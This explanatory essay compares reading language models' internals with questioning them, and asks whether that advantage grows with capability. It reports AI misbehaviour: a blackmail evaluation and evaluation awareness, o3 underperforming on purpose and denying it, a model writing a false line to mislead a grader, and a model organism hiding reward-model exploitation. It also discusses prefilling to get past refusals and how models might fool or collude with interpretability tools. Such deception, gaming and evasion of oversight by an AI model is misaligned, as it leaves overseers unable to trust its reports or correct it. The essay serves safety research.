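# Whether the advantage of reading a language model's internals over asking it grows with capability

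## What is the difference between reading a model's internals and asking it?

Language models such as Claude and GPT turn input text into output text through a very large calculation on lists of numbers. Researchers who want to know why a model did something, or what it would do in other situations, can question it and watch how it behaves, using only the text. This is called black-box questioning. They can also examine the numbers inside the calculation, which is called white-box reading. Researchers disagree about whether the advantage of reading over questioning grows as models become more capable.

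A test that Anthropic runs on its Claude models illustrates the difference. In a simulated setting, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and that he is having an affair. Anthropic wants to see whether the model will blackmail Kyle to stay in service. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 declines to blackmail him. The model's written reasoning doesn't mention any suspicion that the scenario is a test.

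If a model refuses because it has recognised a test, it might act differently towards a real engineer, and Anthropic learns very little from the refusal. Researchers call such recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model puts it into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that recent Claude models have sometimes written in their reasoning that a scenario of this sort looks like a safety test.

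An investigator can ask a model whether a transcript came from an evaluation, read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, or use a tool to translate into words the numbers the model computed while writing. Anthropic used such a tool, and its output included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A separate model wrote that sentence as a description of the numbers, so it is not the first model's own statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nobody can check the description against what the first model really believed, because those beliefs can't be observed.

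### What there is to read

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates something from the list and the lists at earlier tokens, then adds the result back in. These lists are the model's activations, and the running list at one token position is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the residual stream to a shared memory. At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, it holds what the model needs to predict the next token. A fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token according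 to the scores, adds it to the text and starts again.

So much of what a model computes never appears in its reply. A model with 60 layers that writes a 1,000-token reply produces 60,000 lists of several thousand numbers each, and the reader sees only the 1,000 tokens. Much of the rest encodes routine details, such as a word's part of speech or the length of a line, and an investigator looking for a suspicion about Kyle has to find it among them.

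White-box reading also uses weights and gradients. Weights are the values set during training, and they stay the same across conversations, while activations change with every text. Gradients measure how much an output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly.

### Tools for reading

The simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher takes labelled texts, such as transcripts of tests and transcripts of ordinary use, and records the activation *h* at some layer for each. She then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the sum *w·h + b* is high for the tests and low for the rest. The same sum, computed for a new transcript, scores how much it resembles a test. Probes take very little compute to run, but each one detects a single property, which the researcher must choose in advance and have labelled examples for. A probe can also detect something that was merely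 correlated with the labels, such as the formatting of test prompts.

A logit lens needs no labels. It takes the activation at a middle layer and sends it straight to the model's final step, as if the remaining layers had nothing to add:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*))

Here *W* is the unembedding matrix, "norm" rescales the list, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of the tokens the model favours at that depth. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face site, compares this to interrupting the model mid-thought. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) applies the lens to a model that plays a version of the game Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "smile", without writing the word itself. The model has to represent the word somewhere to give sensible hints, so the place to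 look for it is among the top-ranked tokens in the middle and later layers.

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores information in the same format, which makes its output from early layers mostly unreadable. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change to the activation *h* shifts the final layer at the current token and all later ones, then averages this over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix *J*, and the formula uses *Jh* in place of *h*. The ranking then reflects which words the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, not only next.

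Both lenses can express themselves only in single tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a vocabulary of its own, a large dictionary of directions that it learns from many activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from that dictionary, called features:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

The *d*'s are the features, the *a*'s measure how active each one is, and nearly all the *a*'s are zero. In the Taboo game, the investigator would hope to find a feature for smiling that stays active while the model gives its hints. Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the dictionary can have unpredictable gaps.

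Probes, lenses and SAEs describe the state a model is in, while gradient attribution is used to find out what led to a particular output. The researcher starts from a token the model wrote and works backwards, estimating how much each internal number contributed to that token's score. Doing this for SAE features produces an attribution graph, a map of which features fed into which others and into the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew one for a case in which they had rigged Claude Opus 4.6's calculator tool to return a wrong sum. The model reported a different figure and did not mention the conflict. An attribution graph can help determine whether that figure came from the tool's result or from a calculation the model had already done internally.

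The newest of these tools, the activation verbalizer, is a language model trained to describe activations in words. A researcher inserts an activation into its prompt where a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes about it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) presents a version that answers a question placed after the activations, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The tool in the blackmail case was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which writes an open description without being asked a question. It is trained alongside a second model that must reconstruct the activation from that description. Free text can express things that no single token or feature can, but it can also be wrong, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and for support from other methods before relying on them.

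An investigator who uses a verbalizer is still getting her answer from a language model, but one that receives activations instead of the conversation and is trained to describe them. The model under investigation, by contrast, answers as an assistant, with whatever habits of tact or concealment it has learned.

### Ways of asking

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) counts a method as black-box if it only feeds tokens to the model and samples its output tokens. This definition covers much more than asking the model direct questions.

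An investigator can start by asking the model directly, either during a task or afterwards. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* describes asking follow-up questions and passing the model's reasoning about them to a monitor, a second model that looks for signs of misbehaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have two reservations about using a follow-up question to detect evaluation awareness. The method relies on an honest answer, and a model that looks back over the whole transcript may connect clues that it had not connected while acting. A "yes" therefore does not show that the model suspected an evaluation at the time.

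Prefilling gets around a refusal by starting the model's answer for it. The investigator asks for the secret, begins the model's reply with "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Language models produce likely continuations, and the most likely one after that opening may be the secret. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) separates this from a weaker variant in which the investigator invents whole earlier turns of the conversation where the model already seems candid. When the paper appeared, Anthropic's interface accepted prefilled responses and OpenAI's did not.

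A technique related to prefilling has the model write the user's side of the dialogue. Cywiński and colleagues reason that training for secrecy mainly affects the assistant character, so the model may reveal more when it writes as someone else. They also describe filling a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant reveals one secret after another, then asking for the model's real secret.

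An investigator can also sample the model's behaviour across many varied prompts, without asking the model about itself or reading its activations. She might run the Kyle scenario hundreds of times with the details changed, or make it more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with exam questions, for example rewriting a multiple-choice chemistry problem as a chatty message from someone who has just run the experiment. If a model behaves worse as the scenario becomes more realistic, that is evidence that it was responding to signs that the scenario was staged.

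Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it differs from asking the model about itself, since the model writes it to get the task done. It still counts as a black-box method, because the chain of thought is text the model produces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some cases and may not remain possible. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" more broadly, to mean the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

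### Not knowing and not saying

A self-report is anything a model writes about its own states, reasons or dispositions. It can fail because the model lacks the information needed to answer, or has it but does not report it.

A model can lack information about the causes of its own behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Anthropic eventually found faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. If a user had asked the model why it was writing Russian, its explanation would probably have been a guess, because nothing in the conversation pointed to those examples. A model also lacks information about much of its internal processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* distinguishes a small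 set of representations that a model can report and reason with from a much larger volume of processing that it cannot report, and compares this to the way people see a face without access to how their visual system put it together.

A model can guess correctly about its internal state, so researchers distinguish self-report in general from introspection, which is self-report that depends on the internal state it describes. If a model rereads the Kyle transcript and correctly concludes that it was a test, that isn't necessarily introspection, because any attentive reader could conclude the same from the transcript.

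In other cases the model has the information but leaves it out of what it says. Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to give advice that fits a woman, on health and lifestyle questions among others, and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The model must represent the gender somehow, because it could not tailor its advice otherwise. Researchers call a model with a deliberately implanted trait a model organism, and the denial here is artificial. But Cywiński and colleagues also point to a reported case in which OpenAI's o3 model underperformed on purpose in a fictional evaluation and denied it when asked. A model can also leave information out without denying it. Nobody in the blackmail run asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether it suspected a test, so if it did, it was not necessarily hiding anything.

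The two failures call for different methods, but they can look identical from the outside. A model may answer "No, I did not think this was a test" either because it lacked the information or because it withheld it. Prefilling and similar methods may draw out something the model withholds, but they cannot draw out what it has no way of putting into words. Reading tools also differ in which failure they can detect. The Jacobian lens is designed to pick out content that the model is disposed to say sooner or later, so it is well suited to catching what goes unsaid but likely to miss processing the model could never have reported. Attribution graphs can reach some of that processing, and so can a probe if someone has labelled examples. Reading could therefore have a large advantage over asking for one kind of failure and only a small one for the other.

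Greater capability could make one of the two failures less common and the other more common. A more capable model may have more accurate information about its own workings, so its answers would less often fail for lack of that information. It may also be able to do more without writing out its reasoning, and be better at controlling what it discloses, so its answers would leave out more of the information it has.

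Some researchers expect reading a model's internals to become indispensable as models improve, because more capable models will leave more of their reasoning unwritten and could misreport it more skilfully. Others expect it to add less and less, because more capable models will describe themselves more accurately and investigators will get better at questioning them.

Whether the advantage grows with capability affects where money and people should go. Reading takes more computation than asking, since an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, while a follow-up question takes one more message. Reading also requires access to the model itself, which outside auditors mostly lacked when Cywiński and colleagues wrote in 2025, and a growing advantage would strengthen the case for giving it to them. Interpretability teams, which build the reading tools, have already had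 to choose where to direct their work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced a turn at Google DeepMind from reverse-engineering whole models to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, partly out of concern that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models grow more capable, making methods that inspect activations more urgent.

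## Why do researchers expect opposite trends?

The case for a growing advantage is mainly an argument about honesty. It has three premises:

1. A capable model can work out what its overseers want to hear.
2. Training acts on what a model writes, so it can reinforce answers that please a grader whether or not they are true.
3. A model's internal computation is harder to fake than its words, because the model uses that computation to act.

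If all three hold, a model's statements about itself become weaker evidence as it grows more capable, while its activations remain about as informative.

Only the first premise concerns capability. The other two imply that reading a model's internals would have an advantage over asking it even if the model were weak, as long as developers had trained it on its answers. The advantage grows only if more capable models get better at giving overseers the answers they want without getting equally good at disguising their activations.

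Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares questioning a model about deceit to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answer may be informative, but you shouldn't rely on it. He also worries that training may reward models for appearing to share their developers' goals when they don't. He wants interpretability to serve as an independent check, like a test set, which is data researchers keep out of training so they can measure what a model has learned. Developers would then have to avoid training on interpretability results. They would also have to limit how often they consult them during a training run, because each decision based on the results leaks a little information into the model.

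The third premise therefore depends on how developers behave. If they penalised a model whenever a probe detected deception, the model might learn to deceive in a way that the probe misses. The premise also leaves open whether anyone can find the relevant computation. For example, the model that Cywiński and colleagues trained to hide a user's gender might represent the gender in a form that existing tools can't detect. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts. Larger models are more complicated. He describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", and interpretability could fall behind. Reading a model's internals may become harder as models become more capable, even if it also becomes more necessary.

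There is some evidence that models write what a grader wants to see. Amodei acknowledged in April 2025 that the experiments in which models lied had used somewhat artificial training, and that nobody had seen models naturally develop a general tendency to deceive in order to gain power. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later described a more modest case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line to the script stating that it had used none. Descriptions from an NLA described the line as an attempt to mislead a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned. Anyone who checked the script could have seen that the line was false, so the NLA added only a likely motive.

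Another argument for a growing advantage is that more capable models, even honest ones, may do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Reading an activation instead of asking a follow-up question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have two reservations about follow-up questions, rereading and honesty, and they prefer an NLA for the same reasons. The verbalizer receives one activation, not the whole transcript, and they speculate that this makes it less able to add its own inferences. Training also pushes it to describe as much of the activation as it can, so it may report a suspicion the model would have denied. They add that a linear probe may have the same advantages.

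The point about rereading is a good criticism of follow-up questions but a weaker defence of NLAs. One activation can carry a lot of information about the text before it, and the verbalizer is a full language model with general knowledge. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records, and the verbalizer went from that topic to a plausible detail, naming a chronicle the text didn't mention. In the blackmail test, it could similarly take an activation that encodes blackmail, an AI system and an engineer with a secret, and infer a safety test even if Claude had made no such inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could in principle go beyond the activation in this way.

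Some of their checks address this problem better than others. When they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the NLA's descriptions mentioned evaluations less often or about as often as before. A verbalizer that guessed from the topic and format would show the same pattern, since the rewriting changed the format. Real user conversations flagged for harmful content are a harder check because they resemble safety tests on the surface, and the NLA seldom described them as tests. The researchers also found that adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations made such descriptions more common, and subtracting it made them rarer. The descriptions therefore depend on something in the activations, but this result doesn't show how much the verbalizer adds.

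As for honesty, training rewards the verbalizer when a second model can rebuild the activation from its description. It gets no reward for reassuring a reader, so the pressure in the second premise is absent. But training penalizes an omission only as much as it harms the reconstruction. These NLAs accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. A suspicion that made up a small part of an activation could be in the unexplained remainder, and omitting it would barely reduce the reward.

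The NLA made omissions of this sort in the blackmail test, where it detected evaluation awareness less often than a grader that read what the model had written. Part of the shortfall arose because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But even at tokens right beside a written suspicion, the NLA's descriptions did not mention it, so a verbalizer can miss a suspicion without any motive to hide it.

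Neither reason clearly becomes stronger with capability. A more capable model may connect more clues when it rereads a transcript, which would make its answer a worse guide to what it suspected earlier. But it may instead connect those clues the first time, in which case rereading would change little. The honesty reason becomes stronger only if more capable models are less candid, or better at hiding things when they aren't candid.

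### Could a model mislead the tools that read it?

To mislead a verbalizer, a model would have to change its own activations so that they produced a harmless description while still supporting a harmful plan. This would be much harder than choosing different words to mislead a questioner. But a very capable model would know from its training data that reading tools exist, and could plan around them.

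The verbalizer itself may be a weak point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes many such tools as fine-tuned from the model they read, so they might inherit that model's evasions. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage with probes, raises the possibility of collusion, in which the tool covers for the model. A linear probe can't collude because it is only a weighted sum, but an activation oracle might, because it shares so much machinery with the model.

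In one case, the model's evasion did not carry over to the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an NLA from a copy of a model organism, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, that had been trained to exploit flaws in reward models (the systems that score answers during training) and to conceal that it was doing so. As the verbalizer's training went on, its descriptions mentioned these flaws more often, and sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study from which the model had learned about them.

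The copied weights may even have helped, since the NLA's own training data contained nothing about the study. But this makes the result harder to interpret, because the investigator can't tell how much of a description came from the activation and how much came from a copy of the model that had stopped concealing things. Getting a description from the copy is closer to asking the model than to reading its internals.

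Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a blind spot that arises even when the model isn't acting strategically. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to play the Taboo game with a secret word such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained activation oracles to read these models. Surprisingly, an oracle trained on the activations of the "leaf" model was the worst at detecting "leaf". In the clearest comparison, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret exactly in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

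A probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance. When the researchers removed the effect of the oracle's training from some of its middle layers, the word became more accessible again. They also tested a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on "moon" did the reverse.

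All the oracles started from the same original weights, so the blind spot came from the activations they were trained on, not from the secret-keeping model's weights. Perhaps a word that is always present doesn't help an oracle tell one activation from another. The experiment used a single 8-billion-parameter model and artificial secrets, so the problem may not be common. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the model might avoid it, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret wouldn't know which version lacks it.

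### The case for a shrinking advantage

The opposite prediction, that the advantage will shrink, rests on the idea that self-knowledge is a capability. Models have become better at describing most other things, so they may also become better at describing themselves, and reading their internals would then add less. The premise is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models have some introspective ability but that it is quite unreliable. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) leaves the effect of model capacity to future work.

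Models may also become better teachers as they grow more capable. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should help its user understand it through conversation. The model would keep track of what the user knows and where she is confused, and adjust its explanations accordingly. In one hypothetical example, a chess-playing model teaches a grandmaster a concept no human has used, with puzzles just beyond the player's ability. An SAE could at best find a feature for such a concept, but it could not explain the concept.

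Kim and colleagues do not expect this method to replace reading a model's internals. It depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, so they consider "inspective" methods, which examine the internals, a better fit for high-stakes safety work. They see the present, while most models are largely cooperative, as a chance for people to catch up. They also suggest combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery", where a researcher alters a model's activations while asking it to explain what has changed, much as a neurosurgeon talks to an awake patient. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with the changes the researcher had made.

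Belinda Li emphasizes training more than conversation. In *Introspective Interpretability* (2026), she imagines a model that diagnoses acid reflux because the user suggested it, even though the clinical evidence points to a different diagnosis. Today's models may explain such a diagnosis by citing the symptoms, but Li wants to train them to report the user's influence. Researchers can use an interpretability experiment to find what affected an answer, then train the model to give an explanation that matches the result. She expects a model to learn this more efficiently than an outside tool would, because it has direct access to its own computations and already uses the same internal representations to understand language.

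Li counts a model as introspective only if it explains itself better than another model could with the same resources. She writes that introspective approaches by definition outperform external ones in the trade-off between scale and faithfulness, but researchers still have to show, task by task, that models meet her definition. Li expects models to meet it on many tasks, but she doubts that ordinary training will produce every kind of self-knowledge, such as the ability to locate which internal components produced an answer.

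Other evidence suggests that training improves self-reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a sceptical review, reports that training on accurate self-reports improved reports in domains outside the training data. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training models to report their learned behaviours, because untrained self-reports are unreliable. Barez and colleagues also conclude that some failures of self-report may reflect current training methods rather than a fundamental limit. They nonetheless consider self-reports weak evidence that needs independent checks. In particular, a model's denial that it has a hidden objective can't establish that it has none.

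Li, and to a lesser extent Barez and colleagues, expect self-report to improve with the right training, but none of them concludes that reading internals will become redundant. Li says introspection isn't meant to replace other kinds of interpretability, and her method needs them to supply its training examples and test its results. Concluding that reading will become redundant also requires assuming that models will eventually report everything an investigator needs, and that she will be able to confirm this without reading their internals.

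### Nanda's case against relying on either

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind rejects an argument he once accepted, that reading a model's internals offers a path to highly reliable safeguards. He first framed the post as a reply to Amodei, but changed this because Amodei had not quite claimed that interpretability was the only reliable path.

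Nanda agrees that behaviour is poor evidence about a sophisticated deceiver, which might recognise a test or fake obedience. But he objects that people hold reading a model's internals to a lower standard. Models store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap, which makes the concepts hard to separate, and the best available tools introduce errors. These problems would remain even if no model tried to disguise its activations. Proving that deception is absent is even harder, because an investigator who finds no deceptive mechanism may have missed one, and can't say whether understanding 99 per cent of the model would be enough.

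He also thinks that questioning can improve. An investigator could edit a model's chain of thought so that the model appears to have concluded that it is not being tested, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. Reading a model's internals would then be one of several layers of defence, useful partly because its errors may differ from theirs. Nanda is not confident in his forecast, especially if AI systems do much of the interpretability research.

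Several readers challenged him in the comments. One pointed out that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, no black-box evaluation can tell them apart. Two models that behaved identically on every possible input would be equally safe, so the argument matters for situations the tests don't cover, including those a deceptive model would wait for.

Another reader argued that experiments on model organisms overstate how well questioning works. Companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into teaching a model organism to hide a trait, so prefilling might extract a secret from a model organism but fail on a commercial model. Nanda agreed in principle and said he had been looking for black-box methods that could still work on models trained this heavily.

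Commenters also responded to the difficulty of proving that a model has no deceptive mechanism. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deceptive mechanism in the rest. Others answered that existing explanations capture perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts they address, and that an apparently complete explanation could still leave something hidden. A different commenter thought that investigators need only learn whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next, which is easier provided the tool's error rate stays the same across models. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes achieved more than 99 per cent confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

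His position is compatible with either trend. He asks whether a method is reliable enough to trust with a superintelligent system, and two methods can both fall short of that standard whether the gap between them widens or narrows.

### Ability and willingness

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers are arguing about different properties. Li mostly asks whether a model can describe itself accurately, while Amodei mostly asks whether it will do so. Both could be right about the same model. Better self-knowledge makes a candid model's answers more useful, but it could make an uncooperative model more dangerous by helping it suppress the behavior that gives it away.

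Even a cooperative model may remain unable to report some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a behaviour that a particular input triggers. A model may be unable to state the trigger even though other interpretability tools can detect it. A verbalizer copied from that model might also be unable to state it. In that case, probes and similar tools would have an advantage over asking the model, but not every method of reading its internals would.

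Amodei fears that training will teach models to give reassuring answers, while Li hopes it will teach them to give accurate ones. The outcome depends on what developers reward. If graders reward explanations that sound good, a model can learn to give them even if they are inaccurate. If the reward depends on whether an explanation agrees with an experiment on the model's internals, the model must be accurate to earn it, at least on questions the experiment can settle.

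But Li also wants training to work in the other direction, changing a model's behaviour and internal mechanisms to match its explanations. This is close to what Amodei warns against, because interpretability results would then shape the computation they are supposed to check. Developers who did this might get more accurate self-reports but lose an independent way of verifying them.

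## How could a growing advantage be measured?

A researcher could test whether the advantage grows by comparing how often asking a model and reading its internals each give the right answer, across models of different capability. But "advantage" has two senses, and the same results can show it growing in one and shrinking in the other.

The simpler measure is reading's score minus asking's score. If reading finds 60 of 100 hidden facts and asking finds 72, the difference is −12 points. An investigator who can use only one method can choose between them based on this difference.

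An investigator can usually both ask the model and read its internals. Asking takes little effort, so she mainly wants to know how many more facts she would find by reading as well. Researchers call the improvement an investigator gets from a tool the tool's uplift. In this example, reading might have found 17 of the 28 facts that asking missed. Its uplift over asking would then be 17 points, even though reading found fewer facts overall.

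The uplift is the share of facts that an investigator finds only by reading. The difference is that share minus the share she finds only by asking, here 17 − 29 = −12. The uplift can't be negative for an ideal investigator, because she can always ignore a tool, but it can be for a real one, who may trust a tool when it is wrong.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, drew the same distinction for probes. They wanted to know where language models store properties such as a word's part of speech. The usual method was to train one probe on the model's activations and another on a baseline, such as a fixed list of numbers for each word regardless of context, and subtract the baseline's score. But if an activation encoded the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run", the baseline would score higher because most words aren't ambiguous, and the activation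 would seem to add nothing. Hewitt and colleagues instead compared a probe given the baseline alone with one given both the baseline and the activation.

In RoBERTa, an older language model with twelve layers, subtracting the baseline's score suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Measuring only what the activations added to the baseline showed that this added information lasted much deeper into the network. Most of the information that faded was information the word itself already supplied. A researcher comparing weak and strong models by subtracting scores could make a similar mistake.

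Uplift also depends on what the investigator can work out for herself. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, in the standard mathematical sense, but a reader without the key can't use it. Similarly, once a model's weights are fixed, its input determines its activations, so in that sense the activations add no information to the text. They help because the model has already partly interpreted the text. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure usable information, which is what a limited method, such as a linear probe, can extract.

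### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An investigator has many questions about a model, such as which phrase triggers a backdoor. The model can state the correct answer with probability *k*, and when it can, it does so with probability *h*. Asking therefore succeeds with probability *kh*. A decoder, meaning any tool that turns activations into an answer, succeeds with probability *r*, independently of whether asking works. Activations may contain information that the model can't put into words, so *r* can be higher than *k*. The investigator can recognise a correct answer, for example by trying out a backdoor phrase.

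The difference is *r* − *kh*. The uplift is *r*(1 − *kh*), the probability that asking fails and reading succeeds.

| Invented model | *k* | *h* | *r* | Asking alone | Difference | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.285 | +0.115 | 0.286 |
| Strong and candid | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 | −0.12 | 0.168 |
| Strong and evasive | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.24 | +0.36 | 0.456 |

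The two strong models have equal self-knowledge and the decoder reads them equally well, so they differ only in candour. The advantage of reading internals over asking is smaller for the candid model than for the weak model, and larger for the evasive one. Belinda Li argues mainly that self-knowledge (*k*) can rise, and Amodei argues mainly that candour (*h*) may fall. Asking improves only if the product *kh* rises.

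In the table, the difference and the uplift move in the same direction, but they don't have to. Suppose a model always reports half of what it knows, and that as capability grows, *k* rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and *r* from 0.2 to 0.5. The difference falls from 0.10 to 0.05, while the uplift rises from 0.18 to 0.275. Two researchers could correctly report opposite trends from these results if one used the difference and the other used the uplift.

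A researcher could also measure how often reading succeeds in cases where asking fails. In this example that rate is *r*, so it rises from 0.4 to 0.6 even for the strong and candid model. That model's uplift falls because asking fails less often, which leaves fewer failures for reading to recover. If the remaining failures are the dangerous ones, the rate may matter more than the number recovered.

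The example depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that reading and asking succeed independently of each other. If the decoder mostly finds what the model would have said if asked, reading adds less. With the strong and candid model, the uplift could be anything from zero to 0.28, depending on how much the two methods overlap.

The comparison also assumes that the investigator recognises a correct answer. In the blackmail test, if Claude denied suspecting a test and the NLA's description implied that it did suspect one, she could not check which was right. If she chose between the two answers by tossing a coin whenever only one method was right, she would succeed 66 per cent of the time with the strong and candid model, less than the 72 per cent she would get from asking alone.

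An experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) illustrates the gap between the two measures. It tested whether models from the open Qwen3 family could tell if a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The model with 4 billion weights got 82 of 1,200 questions wrong. A linear probe got about 52 of those right, but got about 30 wrong that the model had answered correctly, so its score was only 1.8 percentage points higher than the model's. An investigator who always knew which of them to trust would have gained more than 4 points, but when they disagree on a yes-or-no question, knowing which to trust amounts to knowing the answer.

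Researchers can also measure something like *k* and *h* separately. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it from the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer several differently worded questions about it. Some of these reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a club instead of which club the band first played at. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first.

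These were facts about the world that the models had no reason to hide, so *h* can be well below 1 without any evasion. The value of *h* also depends on how the investigator asks. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models encode more but don't necessarily recall it better, so *k* and *h* need not rise together.

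### Whose capability?

"More capable" can describe the model under investigation (the target), the investigator, or the decoder. A more capable target could make asking either more or less informative, and its internals may be harder to read. A more capable investigator asks questions that draw out more of what the target knows, and is better at spotting a false reading. A more capable decoder extracts more information from the same activations.

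The target model, the investigator and the decoder tend to improve together. Auditors increasingly use language models as investigators, and developers often build a verbalizer, which is a kind of decoder, from a copy of the target. A new generation of models may therefore give a company a new target, investigator and decoder at once. If reading internals then works better, it isn't clear which of the three caused the improvement.

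A more capable verbalizer can score higher without reading activations any better. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined tests in which a verbalizer answers factual questions from a target's activations, such as what currency a country uses. They gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights the same questions and the target's input text, but no activations. It answered 64 per cent correctly, the same as a verbalizer trained to read activations, while an untrained method scored 38 per cent. In another experiment, they gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target lacked, and it tended to answer from its own knowledge.

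A verbalizer that knows more about the world could score higher on such a test even if it extracted no more from the activations. To correct for this, researchers can run the verbalizer on the text alone and count only the improvement from adding the activations.

To separate the three kinds of capability, a researcher would have to vary them one at a time. She could test the same investigator and decoder on increasingly strong targets, then return to one target and use increasingly strong investigators. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) partly does this by measuring uplift with more than one target and several investigators.

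Varying only the target model is the cleanest way to test whether more capable models are harder to learn about by asking. But a company deciding what to fund will be using the auditors and tools available when those models arrive, so it also needs to know what happens when targets, auditors and tools improve together.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that controlled how truthful a model's explanations were. They were concerned about what they call the elicitation confounder, where an investigator may credit a white-box tool with finding a hidden behaviour that a better question would also have found. They criticise AuditBench, a collection of model organisms for testing auditing agents, for leaving this possibility open.

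In the invented example, poor questioning makes *h* lower than it could be, which inflates both the difference and the uplift. It could also create a false trend if researchers were better at questioning some sizes of model than others.

Zhong and colleagues derive a limit on how much a tool can help. Let *Y* be the model's yes-or-no decision on a new case *X*. The investigator has some examples of earlier decisions, *D*, and the model's explanation, *V*. *W* is the output of the white-box tool, and Acc* is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, together with the new case:

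0 ≤ Acc*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

*I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has everything else. It is measured here in nats, and the outcome of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

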